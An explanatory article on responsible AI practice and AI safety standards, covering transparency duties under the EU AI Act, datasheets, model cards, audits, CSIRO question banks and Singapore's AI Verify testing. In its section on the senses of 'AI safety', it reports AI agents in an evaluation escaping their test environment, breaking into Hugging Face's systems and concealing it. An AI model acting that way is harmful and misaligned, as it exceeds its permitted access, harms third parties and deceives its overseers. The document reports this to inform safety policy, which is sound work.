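# Responsible AI practice as a basis for government-led AI safety standards

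## What responsible AI practice and an AI safety standard are

Responsible AI practice is the routine work by which an organisation applies ethical and safety principles to the artificial intelligence (AI) systems it builds or uses. *Responsible AI explainer* (Trend, Zhu and Lu, 2023), a short guide from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, describes responsible AI as developing and using AI to benefit individuals, groups and society "while minimising the risk of negative consequences". An AI safety standard is a set of requirements for preventing harm from AI, each stating what someone must do or achieve precisely enough for somebody else to check. The standard is government-led when a government writes, commissions or enforces it. Practice and standard overlap a good deal, but outsiders can't verify all of a company's careful habits, and a company can meet a standard while being careless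 about everything the standard leaves out.

A developer designs, trains or supplies an AI model (the trained program) or an AI system (the working product around it). A deployer uses a model or system to provide a product or service. For example, a software firm that trains a language model is a developer, and a shop that uses the model on its help page is a deployer. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer a "provider", and the name on the product helps determine who counts as one. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that modifies another firm's generative system and puts it into service under its own name also becomes a provider.

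### The usual parts of the practice

Governments' lists of good practice differ in length and wording but cover much the same ground. Most of it appears in the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption*. A shop that wanted a chatbot to answer its customers' questions would, on that guidance, do roughly the following:

- Accountability: it names a person who answers for the chatbot, gives that person real authority, and settles with the supplier who fixes what.
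- Impact assessment: it works out whom the chatbot could affect, and how. The UK government, in a questionnaire on managing AI, includes both "intended use and foreseeable misuse" in its definition.
- Risk management: it estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, compares the result with limits it set beforehand, chooses controls, and then checks whether the controls worked.
- Data governance: it records where the data came from, whether it has the right to use them, and how it protects personal information.
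- Testing and monitoring: before launch it writes down the results the chatbot has to reach, runs the tests, and gets the accountable person's sign-off. It keeps watching afterwards, because the answers can change.
- Transparency: it tells people when they are dealing with AI and what the system cannot do.
- Human oversight: trained staff can step in, override the chatbot or switch it off.
- Redress: a customer whom the chatbot has treated badly can complain, challenge the outcome and get a remedy.

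How much of this the shop needs depends on the use. The Australian Government counts a chatbot as low-risk if it answers simple questions during business hours while a member of staff can watch it. The same chatbot needs more if it runs all night, unsupervised, on harder questions. Organisations that work from existing frameworks can most easily overlook redress. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, says in its own guidance on responsible AI that other frameworks treat remedies and the involvement of affected people less fully. That is a weakness because, as Zhu cautions in the CSIRO guide, organisations cannot always verify full compliance with responsible AI principles before they deploy a system.

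### From principle to judgement

Nobody can directly check a principle such as "be transparent". Making it checkable takes several steps, from principle to practice, then to a requirement, to evidence, and finally to someone's judgement.

In the UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, a guide for public servants, transparency means communicating information about a project, its processes and its data in a form that people can easily access and understand. This information includes the origin of the data, the source code and the reasons for refusing someone a benefit. A practice is one specific thing that staff can do routinely. The Australian Government gives the example that a customer helped by a chatbot should know it is not a human specialist.

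Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction starts. The duty falls on the chatbot's supplier, or on the shop if it built the chatbot itself. The European Commission expects a single prominent notice before the first exchange to be enough in most cases. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, and neither is a general line such as "Services on this website use AI". The word "assistant" alone is too ambiguous, and "this system uses LLMs" is inadequate because it names a technology (large language models) without explaining what the customer is talking to. Where the user may be a child, or the subject is health or money, the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary. The duty does not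 apply if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with AI.

An inspector can open a new session, see whether the notice appears before the first reply, and then ask the chatbot whether it is human. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework that companies can apply to their own systems, lists each process with the evidence for it and a choice of yes, no or not applicable. For this duty, the evidence includes labels and disclaimers, as well as interviews or questionnaires with people who have just tried the system, to find out what they misunderstood. A policy document shows only that the company intended to tell its customers, while checking the screen shows that it did. Only the interviews or questionnaires give evidence of whether customers understood.

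The interviews could also yield a metric, which is a defined way of measuring a property of a system or process. One example is the share of test users who know afterwards that they were dealing with a machine. A regulator could set a pass mark for this share, say 95%. The Commission leaves more for the judge to decide because it relies on a description instead, under which a notice is clear if people can notice it, easily understand it and access it.

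Somebody then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. In a formal conformity assessment, the organisation or an outside body checks a product or process against the requirements. According to *What are standards?*, an introduction from the British AI Standards Hub, organisations can generally declare their own conformity, except in high-risk fields such as medical device manufacturing. Assurance is the wider term for evidence and independent checking that give others grounds to trust a claim about an AI system. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for the British public sector, distinguishes testing, which generates evidence, from evaluation, which interprets it, and assurance, which gives people confidence in the system. For the chatbot notice, the decision falls mostly to national market surveillance authorities, which enforce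 product rules in the EU. They can act on a complaint, and a breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

Each step made the requirement easier to check but also narrower. A principle about openness became a notice on a screen, and a chatbot can display that notice correctly while giving a customer wrong information about a refund, which other requirements have to address. In *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, Schiff (2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and counts this among their main difficulties: purely technical terms poorly capture ideas such as fairness, well-being and transparency.

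### Guidance, standards and law

The AI Standards Hub calls standards "agreed ways of doing things". They guide behaviour and give other people a basis for judging it. In AI policy, the word covers documents that differ in status. The Australian Government's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* sets out what that government expects in ten "guardrails", the Australian term for groups of practices that organisations developing or deploying AI should follow. In contrast, recognised standards bodies develop formal standards by consensus. The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* lists the main bodies: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) at world level, CEN and CENELEC at European level, and national members such as the British Standards Institution.

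| Kind | Who writes it | Who must follow it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Usually a government department | Nobody | UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* |
| Voluntary standard | A government or an industry group | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Australian Government's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* |
| Formal standard | A recognised standards body, by consensus | Nobody, unless a contract or a law requires it | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI |
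| Law | A legislature | Everyone within its scope | The EU's AI Act |

A document's title doesn't reliably show which row it belongs in. Central government departments in Britain that deal with the public must publish records of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, so that "standard" is compulsory for them. The Commission's guidelines on chatbot notices are not binding, although the law they explain is, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret that law authoritatively. Harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested, fall in between. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal duties. It may comply in another way, but it must then show that it meets those duties.

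### Standards for organisations and standards for products

ISO/IEC (2021) define a management system as the connected elements of an organisation that set its policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them. A management-system standard sets out how an organisation should run those processes, but does not itself set a level of safety for the product. A performance standard sets a result that the product must reach in a specified test.

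The AI Standards Hub's everyday examples illustrate the difference. Rules on how factories work help keep supermarket food safe. A standard for a medical device can set how accurate it must be in a test before a hospital may treat it as safe. A factory inspector looks at routines and records, while a device inspector measures the device. A management-system standard for the chatbot would require the company to have a disclosure policy, a person in charge of it and a regular review. The 95% pass mark would belong in a performance standard.

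Both types have advantages and drawbacks. Schiff observes that outsiders can verify a process fairly easily, but that companies may comply only superficially. Targets for results let companies choose how to meet them, but auditors may struggle to measure the results, and companies may game the targets or not know how to reach them. Many standards mix the two. In Schiff's assessment, even the ISO/IEC documents on testing AI for robustness and bias, which deal with how a system performs, often do not set a numerical threshold, and part of the reason may be political. The AI Standards Hub points out that countries can agree on how to describe a risk, but that a worldwide standard cannot decide for them how much risk is acceptable.

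### Two senses of "AI safety"

People also use the word "safety" in different senses. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the UK Parliament, reports that the British government understands it as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. In this broad sense, a diagnostic tool that works less well for ethnic minorities is a safety problem. Other people use the word mainly for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They worry that these models could cause severe harm by helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or escaping human control.

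That last worry has already come true. In the summer of 2026, according to Rough, AI agents running on an OpenAI model in an internal evaluation escaped their test environment, broke into the systems of the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done.

A standard for safety in the broad sense could easily miss a case like this, because it typically starts from how a system will be used. The organisation writes down what the system is for, asks whom that use could hurt, and chooses controls to match. At OpenAI the harm arose in a test that involved no customer, so an on-screen notice and a complaints procedure would have made no difference. A shop also could not find out for itself whether the model behind its chatbot would help someone to design a virus, because that takes specialist tests and good access to the model. Redress is of little use against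 such a risk, since it works only when a harm is small enough to put right afterwards. Some developers of frontier models publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks they test for, at what thresholds, and what they will then do. Governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and develop methods for doing so.

Responsible AI practice and AI safety standards partly overlap. In its *Guidance for AI adoption*, the Australian Government asks developers of general-purpose models for safety evaluations that "scale with model capabilities", and its examples include cyber-attack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. But these are a few lines in a long document for organisations of every kind, and each organisation sets its own limit on acceptable risk. A developer could follow them fully and still release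 a model that a government would consider too dangerous. Safety tests can also miss harms that responsible AI practice addresses. For example, a test for knowledge of pathogens will not reveal that a hiring tool rejects qualified women. Rough also reports the view that safety depends on the setting in which people use a system as well as on what the model can do. On that view, even a thoroughly tested model is not safe in every setting.

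### What a government can do with existing practice

The easiest option is to publish good practice as guidance. The UK government does this with its ethics framework and adds a self-assessment tool for project teams. Guidance helps organisations that already want to behave well but don't know how, but it cannot compel the others to do so.

Governments also buy a lot of software and can require good practice from their suppliers. The UK government suggests that public bodies ask, before signing a contract, where the training data came from, whether the system performs differently for different groups of people, and how often a language model "hallucinates" (produces plausible falsehoods). The Australian Government put procurement advice into its voluntary standard so that private deployers would also use their contracts to pass its expectations on to developers. *Technical Standards*, from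 the Australian policy institute ASPI, notes that formal standards often end up in government procurement contracts. This method depends on the buyer's bargaining power, and a small firm probably has little when dealing with the supplier of a frontier model.

Testing requires more than a supplier's answers. Under *Statement 27* of the Australian Government's technical standard for its own agencies, an agency must test whether people can control a system and whether the system meets its transparency requirements. A human must verify the design of the tests. The agency is testing a system it intends to use itself, whereas an AI safety institute tests a private company's model and therefore needs either the company's cooperation or the legal power to compel it.

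Finally, a government can write the practice into law. *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes a range of ways to do this. The government can draft binding requirements itself, or it can refer to a formal standard in regulation, either making it compulsory or accepting it as one way to comply. Referring to a standard lets the government draw on technical knowledge that its own staff lack. Schiff objects that this moves detailed decisions from accountable legislators to "relatively opaque" technical bodies, some of which industry has captured. If a legislature cites a management-system standard without adding its own limits, each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

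## From ethical principles to working practices, 2018 to 2022

Most of the practices that governments now write into guidance and law were developed between about 2018 and 2022. Companies and governments first published principles. Critics soon objected that nobody could build anything from a principle, and researchers, many of them at large technology companies, created forms, reviews and design features that ordinary teams could use.

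### What the principles had in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed AI ethics guidelines and found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. Dignity was in only 13 and solidarity in 6.

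Three sets of principles from public bodies had lasting influence. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and a group of more than 50 experts did the preparatory work in four meetings. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions now endorse it. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) came from its independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, which received more than 500 comments on its first draft. The Australian Government's voluntary *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) followed in November. Five companies, including Microsoft and two large banks, agreed to test them, according to Global Government Forum's *Businesses to trial Australian government’s AI principles* (2019).

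| Theme | OECD | EU expert group | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Societal and environmental well-being | Human, societal and environmental wellbeing |
| Rights | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Under human agency | Human-centred values |
| Fairness | Under human rights | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness |
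| Privacy | Under human rights | Privacy and data governance | Privacy protection and security |
| Safety | Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Reliability and safety |
| Openness | Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| Human oversight | Under human rights | Human agency and oversight | Under accountability |
| Challenging an outcome | Under transparency | Under accountability | Contestability |
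| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |

The headings match closely, but the documents differ on much of what falls under them. Jobin and colleagues found that, for transparency, some documents called for disclosing source code, some the system's limitations, and others the name of whoever was responsible or the amount of money invested. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, while private companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

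On safety, the OECD wants AI systems not to pose "unreasonable" risks in normal use or foreseeable misuse. In 2024 it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The Australian Government asked that systems operate reliably in line with their intended purpose. Neither body set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

The European expert group came closest to producing something a team could check. It piloted a list of questions in the second half of 2019, interviewed fifty selected companies and other participants about it, and published the final version as the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment* (2020). On human oversight, for example, a team answers whether there is a "stop button" and whether the people in charge have had specific training.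 The safety questions include whether the team has defined risk levels for each use and attacked its own system to find weaknesses. The group recommends that designers, data scientists, procurement staff, lawyers, managers and front-line employees answer together. Teams can add or leave out questions as they see fit, and the group's members decline to guarantee that a system which has gone through the list meets the seven requirements.

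### Mittelstadt's objection

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, observed that the new AI principles closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics, which have strongly influenced how doctors behave. He argued that the principles work in medicine because the field supports them in ways that AI development did not.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to promote the patient's interests, whereas a company's developers owe their main duty to its shareholders. Medicine has centuries of argument about what a good doctor does, some of it prompted by scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, and software engineering has nothing so detailed. Medicine also has ethics committees, professional boards and licensing bodies that turn a principle into a decision about a particular case. A negligent doctor can lose the right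 to practise, while a programmer excluded from a professional society can keep working.

Part of the trouble is that people can sincerely disagree about what words like "fairness" require, and their different answers lead to different systems. A short principle hides the disagreement until developers have to build something, and they then settle it as they see fit. Signing up to such a principle requires nothing of a company and may improve its reputation at once. It also gives politicians a reason not to regulate.

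Mittelstadt also cited evidence on codes of conduct. One study found that the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, had little effect on engineers' day-to-day decisions. A meta-analysis found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did make a difference where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

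Mittelstadt seems right that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. It is less clear that AI has to become more like medicine, though one of his five recommendations is to license the developers of high-risk systems. Aviation suggests another route. Aircraft makers also have shareholders, yet *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) reports one commercial airline accident per two million flights. It credits a long joint effort by manufacturers, airlines, governments and regulators. The industry also sets a numerical limit for critical systems, which may fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. Of the four things Mittelstadt found missing from AI, shared aims and a long professional tradition therefore look less essential than working methods and enforcement.

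Principles can also achieve more over time than Mittelstadt might have expected. In a voluntary checklist in 2020, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asked whether users know that they are dealing with an AI system. Telling them is now a legal duty under Article 50 of the EU AI Act. That took legislation, which supports Mittelstadt's point about enforcement, but the checklist already contained the substance of the duty.

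### Datasheets and model cards

The missing methods were already being developed when Mittelstadt wrote, and some of the earliest tools were forms. *From What to How* (2019), a review of the tools then available, still found a large gap between principles and practice, which it attributed partly to subjectivity and a lack of standardisation.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every dataset have a datasheet, like the sheets that list an electronic component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The dataset's creators fill it in by answering questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it should and should not be used for, how they will distribute it, and who will maintain it. A firm that collected customers' messages to train a chatbot would have to write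 down whether the customers knew about the collection, whether they consented and how they could withdraw that consent. The paper advises creators to read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans.

Gebru and colleagues revised the questions for about a year, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. These teams were likely to avoid questions about law and ethics when they were grouped in a separate section, so the researchers spread them among the practical questions. They also reworded questions that invited a yes or no answer. On lawyers' advice, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked factual questions that would bring out the same information without asking an engineer for a legal judgement.

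A datasheet is the creators' own account of their dataset, and Gebru and colleagues do not present it as proof of what the dataset contains. They expect teams to write one only if it fits their existing workflow. They also warn that the information in a datasheet may expose the company to legal risk, which gives a cautious company a reason to disclose less.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a companion form for trained models. The organisation that releases a model writes its model card, which is one or two pages long. The nine sections cover basic details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. The section on intended use also lists out-of-scope uses. For example, a card might state that a text classifier is unsuitable for very short texts.

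The results are probably the most useful part of a model card, because Mitchell and colleagues want developers to break them down by group and by combinations of groups. A well-known test of three commercial gender recognition systems, cited by Gebru and colleagues, found near-perfect performance for lighter-skinned men and error rates of up to 33% for darker-skinned women. A single overall score can hide a gap of that size. If darker-skinned women made up a tenth of the people tested and the system made errors only on them, a 33% error rate for that group would produce an overall rate of 3.3%. American judges once made a similar mistake when they reasoned that General Motors could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. The women were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men who worked in the factories.

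A model card has no pass mark. The developer chooses which metrics and groups to report and may leave out proprietary techniques, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to describe the training data in full. Still, a buyer can compare two cards that report the same test, and a regulator could set a threshold for the results.

### Audits and impact assessments

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, wanted companies to audit their own systems before launch. In their proposal, a dedicated team of employees checks the development process against the company's declared principles, and its findings can lead the company to abandon the product. The audit proceeds through scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection, with a written record of each stage. They describe the audit as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and consider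 its slowness an advantage.

Raji and colleagues took one of their tools, failure modes and effects analysis, from safety engineering. A team lists the ways a design could foreseeably fail, works out the effects of each failure, and then changes the design or prepares a response. Raji and colleagues knew of no one who had applied the method to ethical risks in AI products on the market.

They preferred insiders because of timing and access. Outside auditors tend to arrive after launch, when a system may already have hurt people. They can send it inputs and study the outputs, but companies often protect the training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. Employees can see all of this, but they depend on the company for their jobs and report mainly to colleagues. And because the audit judges a system against the company's own principles, a firm with undemanding principles could pass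 honestly.

The Canadian government made self-assessment mandatory for federal departments. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using an automated decision system, and must publish the result. The department's own staff answer a questionnaire about the project, the data and the people affected, and their answers produce a risk score that sets the impact level. Level I, for scores up to 25% of the maximum, covers brief and reversible effects, while Level IV, for scores above 75%, covers irreversible and perpetual ones. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.

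If the answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the questionnaire takes 15% off the risk score. A system that scored 55%, in level III, would then fall to level II, where the rule about a human decision no longer applies. So a department's description of its own safeguards can loosen the rules it must follow, although publication lets outsiders dispute that description.

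Some companies wrote binding rules for themselves. Microsoft published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard in June 2022. It divides the company's six principles into 17 goals, each with requirements that product teams must meet, beginning with an impact assessment early in development. For some fairness goals, a team must set targets for performance across demographic groups and test the system against them. This comes close to a performance standard, except that the company chooses the targets and judges the results.

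### What engineers did in practice

For *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021), Lu, Zhu and colleagues from CSIRO asked 21 scientists and engineers who build AI systems how they dealt with ethical issues. The interviews took place between February and April 2021, and all the interviewees worked at one national science agency. Ten worked mainly in computer science and the others in health and biosecurity or on land and water. More than half led a team or a group. Each received a summary of Australia's eight principles before the interview.

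Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the interviews, transparency in 18 and privacy in 17. Contestability came up in only 8, and human-centred values in 3. The interviewees had just been shown a list of principles, so these counts are better evidence of what they were thinking about than of what they did.

The interviewees did describe some careful work. One project had gone through a lengthy privacy assessment. Doctors using one clinical system could refer a patient for review even if the software had not flagged that patient as high risk. Some teams had chosen a model they could explain over one that performed slightly better, and most interviewees kept their code under version control. One interviewee recalled searching a large amount of data by hand to make sure no person appeared in any frame.

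Teams typically assessed ethical risk only once during development, even though some of their systems kept learning from new data. They often left ethical requirements out, or wrote them as broad aims that nobody could verify. A project to forecast grass yields, for instance, had an environmental benefit as its stated objective. When two principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and overrode the other without consulting the people affected. There was strong interest in monitoring systems after release, but little guidance on how to do it.

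Lu and colleagues believe their findings apply to most teams developing AI, which is a broad claim to base on one employer. However, that employer is a public research agency, which presumably feels less pressure to ship products than a technology company does, and its staff still had these gaps. Commercial pressure, which is central to Mittelstadt's account, is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. For some of the staff, the larger problem seems to have been the lack of a method for applying ethical principles, rather than the lack of a reason to apply them.

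### Reusable designs

CSIRO responded with a collection of patterns, which in software engineering are written solutions to recurring problems that other teams can reuse. For each pattern, Lu and colleagues recorded who should use it, at which stage, which ethical principles it serves, and its benefits and drawbacks. The collection grew into the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). By January 2023 it held 63 patterns, according to *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023): 24 for governance, 17 for the development process and 22 for the product.

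*Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes the product patterns. One is the AI mode switcher, which lets people start or stop the AI component as needed. In high-risk situations, the component can be limited to making suggestions, which a human expert approves or overrides. If a decision turns out badly, a fallback returns the system to its previous state. A built-in guard keeps the component within the risk categories its designers allowed, and a kill switch turns it off immediately. These features take extra development work and are less suited to real-time systems. A switch can also fail. One person CSIRO interviewed in 2021, who worked with drones, pointed out that a remote pilot might flick the switch and get no response because the radio link was down.

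A bill of materials is a machine-readable record of every component in an AI system, with its name, version, supplier, dependencies, author and date. It helps firms keep track of components because they often build AI systems from other firms' parts. A carmaker that bought its navigation component from another firm could use the record to find out which version was in each vehicle. The record takes effort to keep up to date, and it shows where a part came from but not whether it is safe.

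The continuous ethical validator addresses the habit of assessing risk only once. It compares a running system's behaviour with the ethical requirements at intervals the team sets in advance, and sends an alert to rebuild the system when it finds a breach. This works only if someone has written requirements that software can test. A validator could not have tested the grass project's environmental objective, and the CSIRO researchers identify the difficulty of quantifying some risks as the pattern's main weakness.

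The Australian Government later named the catalogue as one of the sources for its practices for assuring AI in the public sector, which include piloting a system on a small scale first. From 2022, researchers also built question banks and catalogues of metrics.

### Incentives and authority inside firms

None of these tools by itself gives an engineer the authority to delay a launch. Mittelstadt reviewed research describing developers under constant pressure to cut costs and increase profit, with managers pushing them to put the company's interests first. Consulting the people affected or adding an ethicist to the team costs money, and companies may drop such work when it conflicts with commercial aims. Most methods for building values into technology had been tried out at universities, a friendlier setting than companies. An employee who put the public first would often suffer for it. Mittelstadt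 took some hope from protests by Google's staff, but thought it unacceptable that people's privacy and autonomy should depend on the conscience of individual developers. He wanted attention to shift from individuals to organisations and their business models.

Research on codes of conduct suggests that enforcement matters a good deal more than wording, and the experience with datasheets supports this on a small scale. Gebru and colleagues were not studying authority, but they noticed that product teams avoided the questions on law and ethics. They could not order anyone to answer, so they solved the problem by rearranging the form. A manager could have enforced the questions by refusing to release the product until the team answered them.

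More recent evidence on dataset documentation is not especially encouraging. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined public datasets and found that the sections on uses were the most complete, followed by those on motivation. Information about how people had collected and processed the data was the least complete and was often missing entirely. Gebru and colleagues had put their questions about consent in the collection section. Public repositories cannot show what companies record internally, and a complete section may still be wrong. But the pattern is consistent with people's incentives, since describing a dataset's uses attracts users, while describing its collection takes work and may invite awkward questions.

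## Turning practices into questions, metrics and tests, from 2022

Early forms and reviews let each company choose its own questions and judge its own answers. An outsider can compare two companies only if both answer the same questions or run the same tests. From 2022, researchers at CSIRO and officials in Singapore built shared collections of questions, metrics and tests, which made responsible AI practice much easier to check. They also ran into a problem familiar from psychology, that a test can give clear, repeatable scores and still measure the wrong thing.

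### Question banks

CSIRO's researchers took most of their questions from the hundreds that governments and companies had already written. They reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk and picked five that were widely recognised, contained questions and came from different regions. *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023) combines the EU expert group's assessment list, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, Microsoft's impact assessment guide, an assurance framework from the Australian state of New South Wales, and the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The five frameworks contained 382 questions. The researchers merged those on similar topics, which left 293, and sorted them under Australia's eight principles.

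Each question also has a level, which determines who should answer it. One set of questions on transparency runs as follows:

- Level 1, for executives: can all users understand the outcome?
- Level 2, for managers: did the team design the system to be interpretable from the start?
- Level 3, for developers: did they look for the simplest and most interpretable model possible?

The follow-up questions are easier to answer with evidence, such as a design document or a record of the models the team compared. But they measure effort, so a team could truthfully answer yes to both and still build a hiring tool whose scores no recruiter understands.

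The researchers tried the question bank on eight projects at a national research organisation in early 2023, in 90-minute interviews. When asked, the leader of a drug discovery project realised they had never considered who owned the chemical formulas stored in partner universities' repositories. Interviewees also complained that there were too many questions and that some were irrelevant to early-stage projects. The researchers were testing their own bank and had no comparison group. The trial is decent evidence that the questions make people think of new risks, but it doesn't show whether they reduce harm.

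*Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) extended the bank to seven frameworks by adding the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. The researchers identified 25 requirements in the Act but needed only 10 new questions, because questions drawn from the voluntary frameworks already covered much of the rest. The ISO standard contributed 30 requirements and 22 new questions. The total still fell to 245, because the researchers had revised the bank after the trial and now linked each question to a stage of development. Coverage is uneven, with 57 questions on accountability and 4 on contestability, which few of the engineers CSIRO interviewed in 2021 had brought up.

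Lee and colleagues also suggest a simple score for companies facing the AI Act. A company answers 21 questions, one for each requirement they identified for high-risk systems, and earns a point for every yes. A score of 21 means full compliance, and a score between 20 and a threshold the user chooses means partial compliance. The score is convenient for tracking progress but a poor guide to legal risk. A company that met every requirement except risk management would score 20, and so would one that had only failed to register its system in a database. Each requirement is a separate duty under the Act, so a company can't make up for missing one by fulfilling the others.

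Lee and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no questions can encourage a "checkbox mentality", and they want evidence with each answer. In a version for investors, they added metrics to the questions, including the number of AI incidents a company has reported to outsiders. Investors can compare companies on this number, but a high number could come from either a dangerous system or an unusually honest company.

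### A catalogue of metrics for accountability

In *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023), Xia, Lu and colleagues tried to do this more systematically for one principle, accountability. They searched academic papers and documents from governments and industry, kept 64 of them, and extracted 11 "process metrics". Five concern who is responsible, four whether anyone can audit the system, and two putting things right after a failure. Where possible, they matched each process with the resources it needs and the products it should produce.

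Incident reporting shows how the three types of metric fit together. The process metric is whether the organisation has a procedure for receiving reports, grading their severity, investigating them and correcting the fault. The resource metric is whether staff have tools for tracking incidents. The product metric is whether the organisation has records of past incidents, with the actions taken, the dates and the people responsible. An auditor would probably learn most from the records, since two years of dated incident reports are hard to produce without following a procedure.

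Most entries in the catalogue are still yes/no checks, so "metric" is a loose term for them. An organisation with a reporting procedure gets the same yes whether it answers complaints in two days or two years. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they had not yet validated the metrics with users. A regulator could go further by asking, for example, what share of reports the organisation resolved within 30 days.

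### Singapore's test suites

Questions and records reveal little about how a model behaves, so Singapore's AI Verify, launched in May 2022, combined process checks with software that tests the model itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* describes the project's aim as letting developers demonstrate their claims about a system, rather than setting ethical standards for them. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), now runs the project.

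The framework covers 11 principles, according to *AI testing and governance framework*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. Only fairness, explainability and robustness have technical tests. AI Verify Foundation's *How it works* explains that a company loads its trained model as a file, along with test data, and the software examines the model's outputs without looking inside it. For the other principles, the company answers process checks and supplies documents. The software then puts everything into one report, with charts showing the fairness results and how many criteria the company has met. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the early version handled models that sort cases into categories or predict a number. It could not test generative AI, and it did not give a pass or fail result.

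Project Moonshot added testing for applications built on large language models. It runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring method, and automated red-teaming, in which software attacks the application to provoke bad outputs. Its Starter Kit tests cover four risks, listed in the AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. They don't cover severe risks such as help with biological weapons, which government institutes test for separately.

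A test run takes a few minutes to set up. In the example in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user connects an application, selects the test for data disclosure, chooses how many prompts to send, and names a second language model to judge the replies. The user then gets a grade from A to E and a report to download. An application that gives only safe replies might get an A whether it was sent 20 prompts or 2,000, but the larger test is much stronger evidence. After 20 safe replies, the application's true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level, compared with about 0.15% after 2,000.

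### What the assurance pilot found

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers real products, including a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an airport chatbot and a bank's email generator. The testers had to come from outside the organisation and test the whole application, not just the underlying language model.

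Testers had major difficulty finding or creating suitable test data in 13 of the 17 cases. They rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except for offensive or harmful content, because no public benchmark could measure whether a chatbot had answered correctly from one company's internal documents. They wrote their own questions, generated artificial ones, or reused old records, which experts often had to label again. In three cases, the application's answers varied so much between runs that testers struggled to repeat their results.

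Most testers used language models to judge replies, since people cannot read thousands of them, and had people check the models' judgments. PwC, one of the testing firms, warned that a judge might favour an application built on the same family of models, though it had not seen this in its own work. Unclear definitions caused smaller problems. For example, a common metric called "faithfulness" can mean that the source document supports an answer, or only that nothing in the document contradicts it. If a shop's refund policy doesn't mention delivery costs and its chatbot says they will be refunded, the answer fails the first definition but meets the second.

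Most of the tests had a few hundred cases each, which is too few to find rare failures. Even specialists can underestimate how many they need. In an article within the report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI says it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99% confidence. The correct figure is around 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would miss the failure more than a third of the time.

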